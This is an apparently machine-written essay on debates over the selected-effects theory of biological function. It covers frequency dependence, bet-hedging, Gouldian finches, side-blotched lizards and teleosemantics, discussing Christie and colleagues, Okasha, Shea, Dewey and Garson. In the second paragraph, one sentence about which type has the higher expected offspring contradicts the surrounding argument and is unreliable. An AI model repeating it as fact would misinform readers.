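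Christie and colleagues reply that this would leave out half the explanation when the environment varies. Their example is bet-hedging, in which organisms give up some average success to avoid disaster. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A risky type has a relative reproductive output of 1 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, while a cautious type has 0.71 every year. The risky type has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.75. But yearly outputs multiply, so its long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.707. This is slightly less than 0.71, so in the long run the ratio of cautious to risky organisms doubles about every 170 years.

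Over any number of years, the risky type has the higher expected number of descendants, although Christie and colleagues say that the cautious type has the higher expected number of offspring. A few very lucky runs of good years account for most of the risky type's average. In a typical run of years it falls behind the cautious type, and over a long enough time it almost certainly will.

Some annual plants hedge by spreading germination over several years. Suppose seeds survive if they germinate in a good year and die if they germinate in a drought. If all seeds germinate the year after the plant produces them, a single drought wipes out the population. If half of them wait another year, the population survives one drought, though not two in a row. Whether this strategy spreads depends on how often each kind of year occurs, so we can't explain it by treating only one kind as Normal. If we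 choose good years, we can't explain why there are still seeds left to germinate, and if we choose droughts, we leave out that the surviving seeds must eventually grow.

### Is part of an explanation enough?

Okasha agrees that defenders of the theory have relied on simple examples, but thinks that most of these cases are harmless. He sees frequency dependence in all of them, even in bet-hedging. (An output of 0.71 gains ground when the rest of the population gets 0.5 and loses ground when the rest gets 1.)

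His first reply is that a function need only be part of the explanation. Fish have gills because gills let them breathe underwater, but a full explanation must also include the genes involved, the alternatives available and the ancestral population. The function explains less in the finches, but understanding why red-heads persist still requires knowing that they win nest holes.

Okasha also imagines a history in which aggression reduced the red-heads' broods less, so that they replaced the black-heads. The function would be the same as in the real finches, despite the different history. He sees no problem with this. The theory is meant to give statements about function an objective basis, without appealing to designers or future causes. This requires the complete history to determine the function, but different histories can give a trait the same function.

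Christie and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They argue that if a function only has to be relevant to a trait's existence, rival theories qualify too. On the organizational theory, for example, a trait's function is what it contributes to keeping the organism alive, which is relevant to why the trait exists. They add that heart sounds would also have a function, because doctors have saved many lives by listening to them with stethoscopes.

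The point about rival theories is good, and Okasha answers it by resting the case for the theory on objectivity instead of explanation. The point about stethoscopes is weaker, because the first two clauses require that hearts varied and that some kinds were more likely to produce the useful sounds. There were no silent hearts for selection to remove, so the sounds would not have a function even if they helped slightly to explain why people with hearts are alive.

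Okasha's second reply relies on his view that an adaptation is a best response. Every trait in use at a stable equilibrium is a best response, so he expects traits there to have functions. This includes the aggression of the red-heads that only ever declined, as long as selection "for" a trait can mean keeping it in the population as well as spreading it. If their aggression stopped winning nest holes at the equilibrium, selection would soon eliminate it.

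### What the function adds about one bird

At the equilibrium, a red-headed bird does no better than a black-headed one, so saying that a particular bird's aggression "evolved to win nest holes" can't mean that the bird is better off red than black. The best-response claim is equally true of this bird and its black-headed neighbour, so it doesn't explain the difference in their aggression, which comes from their parents.

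The statement does add something if we compare the bird with one that attacks just as often but can't take nest holes from Doves. When a quarter of the population are Hawks, a Hawk gains 3 on average from driving off Doves and loses 1.5 in fights with other Hawks. The bird that can't take holes would have only the loss. Winning nest holes makes up for the losses from fighting for every red-head at the equilibrium.

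Zachary Gabor's commentary, *Selected Effects and Comparative Propensities*, similarly argues that red-heads should be compared with red-heads, or similarly aggressive birds, that were worse at taking nest holes. Red-heads don't persist by being better at this than black-heads, because black-heads don't try to take nest holes. If selection removed the aggressive birds that were worse at it, then the function of today's red-heads' hormone levels is to drive out competitors.

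This would also help with the case where red-heads only declined, since good fighters could have been replacing poor ones while black-heads became more common relative to both. But it makes the function depend on history, so biologists would have to establish that such poor fighters existed and that their hormones made the difference. It also doesn't explain the three-to-one ratio, which still requires knowing how each type's fitness changes with its frequency.

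### When animals inherit only a probability

Okasha raises a problem that Christie and colleagues did not discuss. When every animal inherits a one-in-four chance of attacking, the function seems to belong more naturally to the act of attacking than to the inherited chance, because attacking wins the resource. But an attacker's own ancestors might all have happened to play Dove.

That will almost never happen for a behaviour this common. If an animal's ancestors had ten contests in total, the chance that none of them attacked is about 6 per cent. With 100 contests, it is about three in ten trillion. The problem is more realistic for traits that appear only under certain conditions. Young water fleas of some *Daphnia* species grow small teeth on the back of the head when they detect chemicals from predators, and these neck-teeth make them less likely to be eaten. A water flea might grow neck-teeth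 even if none of its direct ancestors encountered the chemicals.

Okasha's solution, to count a trait's effects across the whole ancestral population, covers this case too. Other water fleas with the same genotype did grow neck-teeth and survived because of them. This change to the theory seems reasonable, because selection acted on the genotype through all its carriers. Okasha thinks the theory needs it anyway, to cover traits that depend on the environment.

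With this repair, the attack has the function of winning the resource. But it is still hard to find a function for attacking with a probability of a quarter, because every probability does equally well against the residents, and this one has an advantage only when mutants are present. A mixture can have its own function if the mixture itself benefits its bearer. When a plant spreads germination over two years, one drought can't kill all of its seeds, as it could if they all germinated in the same year.

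### Can a strategy have a function if the population keeps cycling?

Okasha thinks the selected-effects theory faces a serious problem when selection doesn't lead to a stable equilibrium. His example is side-blotched lizards, where most males at any time would do better with another strategy. He thinks the orange males' aggression isn't for anything, but the theory gives it a function because orange males had some advantage whenever they were spreading, such as access to territories with many females. He raises the same objection about populations that selection leads to a fitness minimum.

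One could require that a trait still be useful today to have a function. Some philosophers have suggested this for other reasons, for example to avoid giving functions to vestigial organs. But then the orange males' aggression would lose its function whenever orange became too common, and regain it a few years later. Okasha finds this odd, and it would be particularly awkward for anyone who wants to use functions to define disease.

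He also argues that when orange is declining, its past advantage doesn't even partly explain how common it is. This seems too strong. If orange rose from 20 to 50 per cent and has since fallen to 35, the earlier rise is part of why 35 per cent of males are orange. His argument works only if we start the explanation after the peak.

The lizards may also be a poor example, since changes in the weather may keep them cycling. Most yellow males have the same genetic make-up as blue ones, so a yellow male may descend from males that never used his strategy, just as a water flea with neck-teeth may descend from fleas that never grew them.

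Other philosophers don't share Okasha's intuition. Dewey's *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.’s Objection* quotes Justine Kingsbury, who replies about the zebras that the theory is "only interested in what they have done when they have contributed to fitness". On this view, the orange males' aggression has a function throughout the cycle but performs it well only some of the time.

Shea (2022), in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, takes a position between these two. Shea's "stabilized" functions are roughly outcomes that a trait produces now because it produced them in the past. Selection can stabilize an outcome, and so can learning from feedback. If a population's cycle stays within limits, we can explain why a strategy is still there after many rounds. Orange, for example, is still there because it beats blue, even though it loses to yellow. If the same effect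 keeps orange from dying out throughout the cycle, Shea thinks that effect could be its function. Shea doesn't extend this to populations that change chaotically or drift in a new direction.

Averaging over a population's cycles may make this more precise, although this step is an inference from the mathematics and not part of Shea's argument. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Over a full cycle, rock gains 1/3 on average by beating scissors and loses 1/3 to paper, so its share ends up where it began. A rare variant of rock that lost to paper but couldn't beat scissors would shrink at an average rate of 1/3, halving about every two units of time. Rock therefore persists in the long run because it beats scissors, and this explanation holds even while rock is declining. As in Gabor's argument, this compares rock with an ineffective version of the same strategy.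 Rock does no better on average than paper or scissors.

The same reasoning would not give the zebras' stripes a function if zebras and flies kept cycling. The orange males have one effect that helps them and another that harms them, and both effects last throughout the cycle. Stripes affect only the number of bites, sometimes lowering it and sometimes raising it, and averaged over a cycle, striped zebras get exactly as many bites as plain ones. The reasoning also fails if the population spirals outwards, because the averages then never settle.

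### Why count only the successes?

Dewey agrees with most of the commentators that the theory is meant to identify the facts that make a statement about function true, not to explain completely how common a trait is. But Dewey thinks Christie and colleagues have found a serious problem. If stripes sometimes deter flies and sometimes attract them, both effects are equally important in explaining how many zebras have stripes, so it is unclear why only one of them should count as the function.

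The simplest answer, that nobody would call attracting flies a function, is circular. The theory was meant to show that functions deserve special attention because selected effects explain traits. If we pick out the selected effects because they look like functions, we assume that functions are special instead of showing why.

Neander gives another answer, which is that biologists can generalize by concentrating on functions. An organ can go wrong in more ways than biologists can describe, but it works properly in only a few. Those few are much the same across a species because selection has spread one design to nearly every member. Dewey objects that this assumes selection consistently favours one design. Neander's wording does assume that, but the objection seems to prove less than Dewey thinks. Gouldian finches have two designs, and two are still far easier to describe than all the ways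 in which a finch's hormones can fail. Neander's answer is harder to defend if the designs keep changing.

A third answer is that we need functions to explain what signals and mental states represent. Dewey considers this the best of the three but calls it a very small win, because most functions, such as the function of a zebra's stripes, have nothing to do with representation. Dewey also doubts that functions can account for thoughts about abstract things, which can't cause or be correlated with anything in an animal's head.

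### What a signal is about

A honeybee's dance may signal to other bees that there is nectar 250 metres away in the direction of the sun. If there is no nectar there, the dance is wrong. Many philosophers try to use the dance's function to explain what makes it right or wrong, an approach called teleosemantics.

Christie and colleagues think that signals are the worst possible case for the selected-effects theory. Giving a truthful signal brings no advantage if nobody responds, and neither does responding if nobody signals, so the fitness of each behaviour depends on how common the other is. The theory works best when one side stays the same while the other adapts to it. Their example is an orchid that attracts male wasps by looking and smelling like a female wasp. The males' way of finding mates hardly changes, so it is easy to say what the orchid's mimicry is for. But the orchid is deceiving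 the wasps, and deception is a strange model for communication in general.

Okasha replies that teleosemantics works well once a population has reached a code in which each danger has its own call. The caller's and listener's strategies are then best responses to each other. The function of the eagle call, for instance, is to make the listener take cover when there is an eagle. In most populations that never reach such a code, he says, the signals intuitively don't represent anything, so the theory has nothing to explain.

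The example of begging chicks makes this less convincing. Begging carries some information at the mixed equilibrium described earlier, but populations that start near it circle it without reaching it. It seems arbitrary to say that begging means something at the equilibrium but nothing in a population that keeps passing close to it.

Shea tries to show that functions give sensible results even when selection depends on frequency. To do this, Shea distinguishes a trait's function from its success condition, the circumstance that explains why the trait's effect was beneficial. The function of a red-headed finch's aggression is to get a good nest hole, and the success condition is that the bird in the hole is the kind that gives up without much of a fight. Suppose a red-head has one internal state when it sees another finch and a second when it sees a nest hole, and it attacks when both occur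 together. Attacking helped its ancestors when the other bird was a passive black-head, so Shea concludes that the first state means "passive finch present" and not just "finch present".

If red-heads meet other finches at random, the state is wrong whenever the other bird is also a red-head, which is about one time in four. The frequency of red-heads affects how often the bird is mistaken, but not what the state means. On Shea's account, the meaning depends only on when and why the behaviour helped, which is the part of the history that the selected-effects theory picks out. This answers Dewey's question well, but only for representations.

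For bet-hedging, Shea assigns separate functions to the seed and the parent plant. A seed that responds to its first spring has the function of germinating that year, which succeeds if it rains. A seed that waits has the function of germinating the following year. The parent's tendency to produce both kinds has the function of producing a mixture, which succeeds if some years are good and others are droughts. Christie and colleagues found no single Normal year for the strategy because they looked for it in the individual seed, but the Normal condition for the parent is the variation between years.

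A signal can also mean more than one thing to different degrees. Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao proposed writing its content as a list of numbers, one for each state of the world. Suppose callers use the same call for eagles and snakes, which are equally common, and never use it for leopards. Listeners respond to it with the right action for an eagle two-thirds of the time and for a snake one-third of the time. Successes with eagles then contribute twice as much to keeping the call in use as successes with snakes, so the call's content is (2/3, 1/3, 0). The call is largely correct when there is an eagle, somewhat correct when there is a snake and wrong when there is a leopard.

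These lists are defined only at an equilibrium. Birch suggests that before a population reaches one, a signal means whatever it would mean at the equilibrium the population is heading towards. Shea objects that chance events and changes in the environment can send a real population elsewhere, whereas its past is settled. One could instead record how much each signal currently contributes to the growth of each type. Shea accepts that this would be well defined in any population, but considers it only distantly related to meaning.

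### The response and later work

Christie and colleagues replied to the commentators in *Let's Get to Work* and, according to PhilArchive's listing, found clear shared themes in the commentaries. In their original article, they had not rejected selected-effects theories altogether. They allowed that philosophers might develop a better one by basing it on the explanations biologists actually give, perhaps in quantitative form.

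Garson, in *Functions and Populations*, still holds that statements about function often causally explain a trait's existence, form or distribution by one of its useful effects. For the finches, the claim about distribution is the hardest of the three to defend, because winning nest holes can't by itself explain a ratio of three to one.

Garson's own theory is broader than the traditional one, because it gives functions to things that last longer than their rivals as well as to things that reproduce more. Critics have complained that it gives functions to too many things, including hard rocks that outlast softer ones on a beach. Garson answers that functions arise only within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing, as rocks on a beach mostly do not. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition*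 is about whether the theory still gives out too many functions when different species compete, since competitors clearly do affect one another's chances. Garson's theory thus requires individuals to interact before anything can have a function, whereas Christie and colleagues think this interaction is why functions explain so little.

*Rethinking Functions* defends a rival account that doesn't require past selection. On this account, a trait's function is its regular contribution to the organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction, so a new trait can have a function as soon as it regularly helps its bearer. A yellow lizard's sneaking would have the function of getting him matings in every year of the cycle, because it does get him some, even in years when he would get more as a blue male. The account avoids the problem of frequency dependence because it doesn't compare a trait with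 its rivals. But without that comparison, a trait's function can't explain why selection kept it rather than a rival.
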